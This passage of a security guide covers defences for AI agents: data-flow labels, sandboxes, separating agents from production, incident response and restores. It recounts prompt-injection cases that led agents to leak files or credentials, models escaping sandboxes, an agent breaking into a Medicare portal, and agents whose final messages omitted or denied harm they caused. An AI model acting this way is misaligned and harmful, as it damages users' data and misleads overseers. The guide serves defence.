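The checks reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, and hiding data in variables recovers part of that loss. The rest of the loss has two causes. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to block. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and better models do this less. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

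The finding of zero successful attacks depends on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data. They marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. A company has no such list of targeted fields and must guess which ones an attacker could write to. The team also did not count attacks that only changed the wording of text the agent passed on.

CaMeL's and FIDES's rules also differ in how much they depend on the writer getting them right. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across several requests, notes that richer records of where data came from can express restrictions that simple labels cannot. With such records, the guarantee depends on each tool's policy, such as CaMeL's rule for `send`, being correct and complete.

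Other recent systems try to trace the influence of untrusted content more precisely. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive tool argument, and NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both models and ordinary code.

### Extending labels to shell commands

FIDES can check a call to `send_email` in advance because the tool's effect is clear. A shell command is harder to judge, because it can start other programs that read files and contact servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with FIDES, extends the labels to the shell by monitoring what a command does while it runs.

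In their example, a user asks an agent to find related research and compare it with a confidential project. One paper the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a package called `acme-compare`, which sends the project's design document to an attacker. A sandbox that allows all network access lets this happen, while one that blocks most of the network prevents it but also stops the agent from downloading the papers.

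FlowSh runs each command in a sandbox and records every file it opens and every server it contacts. The label of a command *c* combines the labels of everything that may have influenced it:

$$\ell(c) = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F(c)} \ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E(c)} \ell(e)$$

*F*(*c*) is the set of files the command opened, and *E*(*c*) is the set of servers it connected to. If the agent passes variables to the command, their labels count too. FlowSh holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them after the command ends if the policy allows them or the user approves. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take back a request that a server has received. It also stores labels with files, so a file containing untrusted text keeps its label in later sessions.

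In the example, FlowSh lets the agent search and download without interruption. It requests approval when the command tries to install the package in a protected folder or send out the design document, and the request names the file or server involved.

Kim and colleagues tested 17 office and coding tasks and 19 attacks with GPT-6.2 Sol, running each three times. Once the model had received the hostile text, they let the attacker write the model's output, so the results do not depend on whether the model resists the attack. In one setting, an ideal approver rejected every call that the attack had influenced and accepted all others. In the other, nobody could approve anything.

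| Defence | Completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0.0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels without shell monitoring | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FlowSh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

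Without a human approver, FlowSh completed only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, but all 24 runs of other tasks. It therefore usually needs a person's approval to do the kind of work that Willison and Meta warn about.

The person approving prompts also matters more than the test suggests, because real approvers are not ideal. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users accept about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. FlowSh's prompts are fewer and more specific, but nobody has yet measured whether people make better decisions about them.

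The monitoring made completed tasks take 17 to 34% longer. FlowSh also ends every process when its command finishes, so an agent cannot leave a test server running in the background. This restriction caused 21 of the 86 failures with an ideal approver on Terminal-Bench, a separate set of 89 shell tasks.

### What the label checks guarantee

If the labels and policies are correct, untrusted text cannot cause an action that requires a trusted call. If the policy also restricts confidential data to its permitted readers, that data cannot go directly to anyone else. These guarantees hold even if the attacker fully controls the model that reads the text.

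The word "directly" matters. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, with the same public parts but different secrets, and let *g* be the effect of a particular sequence of agent steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

If the agent takes the same steps, an outsider sees the same results whatever the secrets are, but the secrets can influence which steps it takes. Suppose an agent reads a customer's credit status, then opens one public web page if the status is good and another if it is bad. Anyone who can see which page it opened learns the status. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would in effect forbid an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after using a tool that may read private data.

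False information inside permitted data also gets through. Instructions in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the user's manager as requested. In the shop, a quarantined model could correctly report the customer's false claim to have returned both the lamp and the chair, and the shop would still overpay. A policy can require message content to be trusted too, but then the agent cannot summarize outside emails for anyone.

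The checks do not detect a mistaken plan. If the privileged model misinterprets the request and writes a program that emails the wrong colleague, the interpreter runs it as long as the policy treats that colleague as trusted. Like Progent, FIDES normally treats the user's request as trusted, including any hostile text pasted into it.

Wrong labels undermine the guarantees without any visible failure. FlowSh treated package repositories as trusted in its tests. If a user's own request leads the agent to install a malicious package from one of them, the install command can keep its trusted label, and the policy then lets it send confidential files to any server.

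Rules that block only untrusted influence also miss most errors that involve no attacker. Grigorev's agent at DataTalks.Club worked from his instructions and his own files, so such a rule would have allowed `terraform destroy`. Kim and colleagues note that their policy can also forbid trusted commands from sending confidential data to people who aren't authorized to read it. This would catch some leaks caused by the model's own mistakes, but it would require more approval requests. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an injection could trigger any action the agent can take for a user. Designers therefore still need to limit tools and credentials, even when all data is labeled.

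### Use in current products

In *Inside the lethal trifecta* (May 2026), Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and advised companies to contain a hijacked model with outside controls instead.

That month, Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, did add such a system, called FIDES. Microsoft's documentation describes it as experimental. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the release, dated 20 May, says that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of allowed actions.

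The situation for coding agents had changed little by November. Kim and colleagues write that today's coding agents mainly rely on approvals and sandboxes, citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and the source code of OpenAI's Codex. This supports McKerchar's claim for Claude Code and extends it to Codex. McKerchar's statement is the only source for the claim about the other four products.

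A company can build the simpler patterns itself. In the shop, a quarantined model could read the customer's email and return items chosen from the order, along with a reason from a fixed list, such as "damaged", "wrong item" or "other". Ordinary code would check these values and pass them to the model that can call `refund`. That model would never see the email. Replies would come from templates. An employee would handle every case marked "other", so customers with unusual problems would wait longer for an answer.

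## Keeping the agent's workspace apart from production

Hostile text or a misinterpreted request can lead a model to run any command its machine allows. A company can limit what such a command can reach in four places: the files and processes on the machine; the network; the accounts for development, staging and production; and the backups.

### Files and processes

On a laptop, the operating system enforces the sandbox. When a command tries to open a file, the system checks the path against the sandbox's rules and blocks access if they don't allow it. The rules also cover every program the command starts, so a Python script or build tool can't delete a folder that a shell command isn't allowed to delete.

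Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but read almost the whole computer. A stray command therefore can't delete files elsewhere in the home directory, but it can read a cloud key there unless the developer has blocked that file. The sandbox also blocks writes to some files inside the project, such as Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Otherwise the agent could write a hook inside the sandbox, and the developer's own Git commands would later run it outside.

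A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolates an agent more strongly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why Cowork, the company's agent for office work, runs code in one. Most Cowork users cannot judge shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that does not depend on their approval. Code in the virtual machine can reach only a folder the user selects and a settings folder. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. One drawback is that a company's security software runs on the real computer and cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

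In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can cause a command to run outside. The first version of Cowork had no such process, because the whole agent ran in a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the part that calls the model out of the virtual machine, because the product had been unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code the agent runs stayed inside.

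### Network destinations

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested hostname against a list of permitted ones. The list stops a command from sending files to an unknown server or contacting a production system that is not on it.

The list works even if the harmful instruction comes from a trusted person. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. A check for hostile outside text would not have helped, because the user supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop this kind of attack, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

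Permitting an agent to reach a domain lets it use everything the service there offers. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, which also accept file uploads. An outside party reported a case in which hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted domains. It now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic recommends treating each permitted domain as a grant of capabilities, so a company should ask what someone could upload or publish there.

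When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, its coding agent, the company lets the agent reach the destinations it is expected to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Separate accounts for production and backups

A company needs separate cloud accounts for development, staging and production, each with its own databases and credentials, because a sandbox on a laptop cannot limit what a credential does once a request reaches the cloud provider. The provider's permission system enforces the separation, so a staging token has no rights in production unless someone grants them.

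Reviewed code may move from staging to production, and invented or anonymized test data may move the other way. If the agent picks the wrong database, it can only be another one in staging. But the separation depends on where the credentials are. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if the token the agent found had belonged to the staging account.

Backups need another account that neither the agent nor the production administrators can use for everyday work. A backup job in that account reads the production database and stores copies, so its credential never has to enter production. The storage service can also refuse to delete any copy before a set date. These measures prevent the fault that made the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS so serious, where one request removed both the data and its nearest backups. The job can still copy damaged data, so the account has to keep older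 versions too. Keeping backups there also creates another copy that someone could leak.

### One change from proposal to production

GitHub's *Agentic Workflows* lets an agent propose a change without permission to make it. It runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a code repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in such a job normally shares one trust zone, so a faulty agent could read other programs' secrets and contact any server. GitHub therefore splits the work into stages.

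Suppose the shop wants an agent to fix a rounding error in its refund code:

1. The workflow starts the agent in its own container, an isolated environment for running programs. The agent can read the repository but not write to it. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the language model, a gateway holds the keys for tools, and a firewall limits network access.
2. The agent edits its copy of the code and runs the tests. It then calls a tool to open a pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. The tool only stores the request, so nothing on GitHub changes yet.
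3. The agent exits, and ordinary code checks the stored request. It confirms that the workflow permits pull requests and that the agent has not exceeded its limit, for example three per run. It also removes secrets and unwanted content, such as web addresses.
4. A separate job with permission to write opens the pull request.
5. The shop's own pipeline tests the change, and an employee reviews it.
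6. After approval, a deployment job applies the change to staging and then to production. Only this job holds the production credential.

If a hostile comment in the repository takes over the agent in step 2, the agent can propose harmful code but cannot deploy it. The checks in step 3 cover the type, number and content of requests, but not whether the code is correct. A wrong rounding rule would pass them, so the shop relies on its tests and the reviewer to catch it.

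GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge pull requests automatically, so the shop has to require the review in step 5. The test job in that step also runs code the agent wrote. If the job holds a production credential, that code can use it before anyone reads the change. Reviewers should check changes to the pipeline's own files especially closely, because those could remove the later checks.

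The agent also needs compilers and other programs from the machine that runs the job. GitHub mounts that machine's files read-only and hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. Developers don't have to rebuild their tools inside the container, but someone has to know which folders to hide.

### Connections missing from the diagram

Suppose the shop's diagram shows the agent and the staging database in one box and production in another. The staging software reads its database address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. Months ago, an engineer changed this setting to the production address and password to investigate a customer's order. The connection failed, so the engineer also added the production address to the network's list of permitted destinations, then forgot to undo both changes. The agent now runs a test that empties the order table before filling it with sample data.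 The sandbox and the network list work as configured and don't stop the test, which deletes the live orders.

A mounted secret can give the agent's workspace access to production even if the two share no database. Suppose a developer mounts their home directory in the agent's container so that Git can find its settings, and the directory also contains a key for the production cloud account. The container still has its own processes and network rules, but any program in it can use the key to act as the developer in production if those rules allow connections to the cloud provider.

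Other connections are just as easy to overlook:

- **Docker's control socket.** This local connection lets programs start containers. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to it in effect gives access to the whole machine.
- **A second working copy.** Developers often give each agent its own Git worktree. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* points out that this separates code changes but not command or network access.
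- **Shared memory.** If a staging agent and a production agent share notes, hostile text in one agent's notes can reach the other. AWS's *Design principles* recommends separate memory for each agent, user and session.

A workaround for a broken tool can also connect two trust zones. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings in Claude Code's sandbox, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. If the script is in the project folder, the agent can edit it before it runs. Anthropic therefore advises adding a rule that requires approval for each run, and reading the script before approving.

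To find such connections, the shop can list every address, credential and writable folder that each zone uses. Anything on both lists connects the zones. The shop should then have the agent run a harmless command that tries to reach production, and check that the command fails. The agent has to run this test itself because commands that a developer types in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

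### Causes in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied how coding agents misuse access to files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Most came from GitHub issues (205), and the rest from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

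The team classified 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define labels for impact and cause. An agent then labeled all 290, and the team reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project: 15% affected system files, 14% the user's own files and 13% secrets. One agent trying to fix a missing file removed all the programs for building the software. A sandbox that confines writes to the project could prevent much of the damage to system and user files. It would not by itself stop an agent from reading secrets elsewhere, and the other 58% of cases did not involve harm outside the project.

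Flaws in the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, the model's behaviour to 168 and the way users approved actions to 105. A report can have several causes. The main problems with harnesses were:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands outside tool policies | 77 | A rule blocks the file-reading tool, so the agent reads the file with `cat` |
| Filters that judge text, not effects | 52 | A filter blocks `rm`, but a Python script deletes the same file |
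| Sandboxes that fit the work badly | 41 | The sandbox blocks the project's tests, so the user turns it off |
| Rigid policies | 130 | A fixed rule lets the agent overwrite uncommitted work anywhere in the project |

The remedy for the first two causes is to check the file access itself instead of the tool or the wording of the command. An operating-system sandbox does this, and so does YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls the editor's automatic approval of terminal commands a convenience, "not a security boundary".

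The other two causes are harder to fix, because stricter rules can make them worse. The 130 reports of rigid policies include rules that allowed too much and rules that blocked legitimate work. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes had both problems, blocking builds and access to graphics processors while leaving the project's own files open to deletion.

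These counts include the 83 weaknesses, so they do not measure how often each cause leads to harm. People also often use GitHub issues to report product faults, which probably raises the share attributed to harnesses. Still, wrong actions by the model contributed to 130 reports and prompt injection to only 21.

### Sandbox defaults in coding agents

Coding agents differ in whether a sandbox is on and what it allows. The table covers commands that agents run on a developer's computer. It is based on documentation from June 2026 for Codex, October for Claude Code, and November for Cursor and Copilot.

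| Agent | Sandbox | Network inside the sandbox | After the sandbox blocks a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | No permitted domains at first; new ones normally need approval | The agent may retry outside; the permission mode determines who approves |
| Codex | On | Off | The agent asks for approval to go outside |
| Cursor, recommended mode | On for commands that can work in it | A built-in list of developer sites | The agent may retry outside after a second model's review |
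| GitHub Copilot CLI | Off | Open | The agent may ask the user to approve a retry outside |

Zhong and colleagues also list the harnesses Gemini CLI, whose sandbox users have to turn on, and OpenCode, which has no sandbox. VS Code's sandbox for Copilot was still a preview in November, and was experimental on Windows. In December, VS Code still allowed outgoing connections by default when the sandbox was on.

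Turning on a sandbox therefore does not always prevent a leak. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes how Copilot CLI keeps the real Git credentials outside the sandbox, much as Docker's proxy does. But by default, sandboxed commands can read developer tools' settings, including stored tokens for package registries. If network access is allowed, a malicious package could read such a token and send it out.

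Cursor's defaults leave a similar gap. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, agents can read files outside the project without approval, and sandboxed commands can contact sites such as `github.com` and any address under `googleapis.com`. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leak. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that requires approval for reads outside the project, but users or administrators have to select it.

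The products also behave differently when the sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if, for example, a required program is missing, but an administrator can make it exit instead. In the Copilot app, the command fails, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults.

Many tools run outside these sandboxes. In Claude Code, these include the built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks, so a rule that stops shell commands from reading a file does not stop the file-reading tool. To sandbox everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox package. Copilot CLI runs MCP servers inside its sandbox by default.

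Cloud versions move the work off the developer's computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases for Codex in the cloud. The first phase can use the network and secrets to install software. The system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall with a list of permitted sites, but GitHub says the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps and that sophisticated attacks may get around it.

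### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks all outgoing web traffic unless a rule allows it. But the sandbox mounts the developer's project directly, so any file the agent deletes there also disappears from the developer's computer. Version control may not help, because Git keeps a project's local history in a `.git` folder, which an agent with write access can also delete. Codex makes that folder read-only by default, while Copilot CLI lets the agent write to it. Pushing work to a remote repository before the agent starts protects the history only if the agent cannot delete it there too.

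Credentials inside the sandbox are exposed in the same way. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

Services that several sandboxes share can link them. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI's test agents ran in separate sandboxes but still exchanged messages and files. A shared package cache can also link sandboxes if one agent can write a package that another later installs. Each sandbox therefore needs its own writable storage, or the shared service has to be read-only for agents.

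Isolation can also fail. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In its products, the established isolation software was dependable, but the network proxy Anthropic had built itself failed. Zed, which makes a code editor with a sandbox for agents, warns that bugs in operating systems and its own code may let an agent escape. Because of this risk, the computer that hosts a sandbox should not hold production credentials or backup keys either.

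## Stopping an incident that has begun

Sandboxes can fail, and an agent can do harm with only the permissions its task requires. When either happens, staff have to notice the fault, halt the agent, revoke its credentials, isolate what it touched and work out what it did. How long this takes depends largely on how the company set up the agent.

Suppose the shop also has a pricing agent that reads suppliers' price lists every night and updates the shop's own prices. One supplier switches from quoting prices per pack of ten to quoting them per item. The agent misses the change and begins cutting the prices of ten-packs to a tenth.

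### Noticing the fault

An alarm needs a definition of normal behaviour, which is easier to write for a narrow job. If the pricing agent usually changes about 50 prices a night by a few percent each, ordinary code can raise an alarm at the hundredth change or at the first cut of more than half. For an agent that holds an administrator's token and does many different tasks, almost any action could be legitimate. Narrow permissions also cause requests outside the agent's job to be refused. A pricing agent has no reason to request customer records, so even one refused attempt is worth investigating.

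Watching what the agent writes about its plans is less reliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* used a language model to read the transcripts of 164 sessions in which agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard, such as a list of placeholder files with no content. The agent never named the hazard in its text before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions, so an alarm that depends on the agent expressing doubt would have missed them all.

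### Halting the agent and revoking its credentials

Staff halt an agent by ending the program that runs its tool calls. Typing "stop" into the chat only adds text to the model's context. Staff also have to switch off the schedule that would restart the agent the next night and cancel any jobs it has handed to other systems. If the pricing agent has submitted a bulk update, the database may finish it after the agent's process has ended. Staff have less to find and stop if the agent cannot start cloud jobs or sub-agents. A halt can also leave work half done, as when Grigorev stopped Terraform midway and then had duplicates to remove.

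A shop that halts its pricing agent also has to revoke the agent's credentials, because any copies would still work. If the agent has its own token, whoever is on call at two in the morning can cancel it without affecting anything else. If the agent shares a token with the checkout, cancelling the token stops all sales, and the person on call may wait for a manager before doing it.

Cancelling the current access token may not be enough. Many agents also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens, and the shop has to cancel that as well. Some services check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires.

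### Isolating what it touched and establishing what it did

Next, the shop has to keep the wrong prices from spreading. It can stop sending the price table to the website and advertisers, and hold orders placed since the first wrong change. Staff can use the blast radius calculation to find which systems to check. If the token can only write prices, they have to search just the price table and whatever reads from it, rather than every database in the account, as they would with an account-wide token. A zone boundary can shorten the search if its logs show what crossed it.

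Staff then need records that the agent could not have changed, such as the database's own log. An entry showing that `pricing-agent` changed an item's price from 40 euros to 4 at 02:14 identifies the cause, but staff could not tell who made the change if the entry were under `admin`, an account that five programs and two engineers use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), agents in many companies run on shared credentials or on rights inherited from whoever created them, and unclear ownership slows the response to incidents.

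Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, code determined whether harm had occurred by inspecting the files, database rows, payments, sent mail and network log after each session. The researchers then compared the agents' final messages with the result:

| Model | Harmful sessions | Final message omitted or denied the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 | 77 (57%) |
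| GPT-5.6-luna | 49 | 18 (37%) |

The count combines omissions with denials, so it does not show how often the agents made false statements. Many may not have recognized the harm, which would fit with their failure to name the hazard beforehand. Either way, an investigator still needs to check the logs when the final message reports success, because the harness's record of each tool call and its result is better evidence than the agent's summary.

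### A bound on continuing damage

A simple formula limits how much harm an agent can do through one token before someone cuts it off:

$$D \le r \times \min(T,\ t)$$

*D* is the number of harmful actions and *r* is the highest rate at which the agent can take them. *T* is how long the token remains valid after the first harmful action, and *t* is the time from that action until staff detect the fault and revoke the token.

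The table applies the formula to the pricing agent, with invented numbers throughout.

| Setup | Wrong prices per hour | Token's remaining life | Time to detect and revoke | Most wrong prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token | 200 | 30 days | 3.5 hours | 700 |
| Faster alarm | 200 | 30 days | 1 hour | 200 |
| Rate limit | 20 | 30 days | 3.5 hours | 70 |
| Short-lived token | 200 | 15 minutes | 3.5 hours | 50 |

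Shortening the token's life from 30 days to one day would change nothing here, because staff revoke it after 3.5 hours. The last row holds only if the agent cannot renew its token. If it can renew it all night, the limit goes back up to 700.

The formula is of little use when a single action does all the damage. At PocketOS, nobody could have noticed the deletion and revoked the token in the nine seconds it reportedly took. Only a limit set beforehand could have helped, such as a token without the right to delete volumes or a delay on every deletion. Measuring *r* in records or euros per hour is therefore safer than measuring it in calls, because one call can affect an entire database.

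The formula also covers only one token. If a thief uses that token to find other credentials, each has its own remaining life and time to detection.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of customers, sales and support requests. In August 2025, a thief used the tokens for these connections to copy data from their Salesforce accounts. The fault lay in how much the integration's tokens gave access to and where Salesloft kept them. The chat agent itself did not choose any harmful action.

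The tokens were in Drift's AWS environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that each customer that enabled Drift had extended its own trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, though most probably saw only an approved app. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder first got into the company's GitHub account in March 2025 and by June had downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder later reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or from there into AWS. Salesloft's later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, lists the theft of secrets from environment variables.

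Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies. The thief queried support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched the copied text for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

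Cloudflare (2025), a network company that used Drift, published a timeline of its own case. The thief first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days working out its size and structure. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs. Customers had pasted secrets into some of their support requests, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

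| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The thief begins using Drift tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | The thief reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts through a second integration, Drift Email |
| 17 August | The thief exports Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
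| 28 August | Google reports revoking the Drift Email tokens and warns that every token stored in Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online, at first without some of its integrations |

The revocation on 20 August came twelve days after the thefts began and three days after the export from Cloudflare. Short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have prevented that export, because the thief had also taken refresh tokens. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its integrations every week. That limits how long a stolen copy works, but a thief who is still inside the vendor's systems can steal the replacement.

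The first response was also too narrow. Salesloft initially told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were not affected, and Google corrected this eight days after the revocation. Since the intruder had reached the place where Drift kept its tokens, it would have been safer to assume that all of them were stolen.

Salesloft could invalidate all customers' OAuth tokens at once by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. But customers who had used API keys to connect Drift to other services had to find each key and revoke it themselves at the service that had issued it.

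Salesforce disconnected Drift and, as a precaution, Salesloft's main product, although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity in the main product. Sales teams could keep working, but their records no longer synchronized and they lost access to current forecasts. On 6 September, Salesloft reported that Mandiant had verified the separation between the two products, and according to SecurityWeek, the connection was restored the next day. If Salesloft had had proof of that separation ready in August, it could have argued for reconnection sooner.

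Some customers had set limits that worked. The thief tried a stolen token on the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity software company. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. CyberScoop explains that few companies restrict addresses this way because the work is manual and requires help from every vendor involved. Sophos used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which Sophos (2025) says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. In Google Workspace, the stolen tokens could open only the accounts set up to work with Drift.

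The theft was also easier to trace because the integration had its own identity. Larsen and colleagues told customers to review the activity of the Drift connection user in their Salesforce logs. Salesloft published the IP addresses Drift normally connects from, so customers could treat a Drift token login from any other address as suspect.

Okta also recommends tokens bound to a private key, as in Niyikiza's draft, though these don't stop a thief who copies both the token and the key from the same server. It also supports a standard way for applications to warn each other of a compromise and revoke tokens everywhere at once. Neither was in general use when the next theft began. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers started stealing Salesforce tokens through another vendor, Gainsight, in late October 2025.

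### Late warning of the Medicare breach

When an agent breaks into another organization's system, the agent's operator can halt the agent, but only the other organization can repair the system, and it can't start until it learns of the breach. When an Australian Medicare statistics portal was breached, the affected organization took almost three months to find out.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training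 and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency.

OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia's security team found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

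OpenAI's email said the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password, so there was no token to revoke. The agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or kept a way back in. But the flaw still existed in September, so anyone else who discovered it over the summer could have used it.

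The ROGUE-AI replication of this incident gave agents a browser with a saved sign-in, and they used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. OpenAI described a different route, so the replication is weak evidence about how the real breach happened.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better. Government agencies can also be slow to report incidents. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covers an audit that examined 165 data breaches Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency had reported 117 of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of them.

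## Restoring what an agent destroyed

By the time the shop has halted its pricing agent and revoked the token, 700 prices are wrong and some customers have bought at them. Staff have four jobs. They restore state by putting the old prices back in the database. They undo the agent's own edits, for example to an import script it rewrote. They compensate for effects outside the shop's systems, such as orders that customers have already paid for. They also repair the integration, because the supplier will send a price list in the same format the next night. No single tool does all of this. For example, restoring a backup corrects the price table but cannot recall a confirmation email.

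### Restoring the database

Suppose the shop makes a full backup at midnight and its database keeps a change log, which records every later write in order. The agent wrote the first wrong price at 02:14, and staff stopped it at 05:44. An engineer loads the midnight backup into a new database and replays the change log up to 02:13, a method called point-in-time recovery. If this copy became the live database, the shop would lose every order placed since 02:13, so the engineer keeps it separate and copies back only the 700 prices that the log lists under the agent's name.

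Kaya and colleagues tested whether the basic backups that database vendors document can reverse an agent's mistakes. A script, with no model involved, made as many as 21 mistakes on each of four databases, such as deleting a table or running a staging cleanup on production. The team then tried to recover a set of protected rows.

| Database | Mistakes with permanent loss, no backup | With the vendor's minimum backup | Change log by default | Administrator account created by a mistake |
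|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 | Not archived | Gone after the restore |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 | On | Still there |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 | Off | Still there |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 | None | Not applicable; no accounts |

The zeros show that the vendors' instructions work. They don't measure how much a real company would recover, because the team made each backup just after filling the database and no legitimate writes followed. In normal use, restoring SQLite from a file copy would lose everything written since the copy.

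The last column matters for security because an administrator account that an agent created, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, still worked after a MySQL or MariaDB restore. The backups covered only the application's data, and these databases store accounts elsewhere, so staff have to check the list of accounts separately. The team did not test backups that include the accounts.

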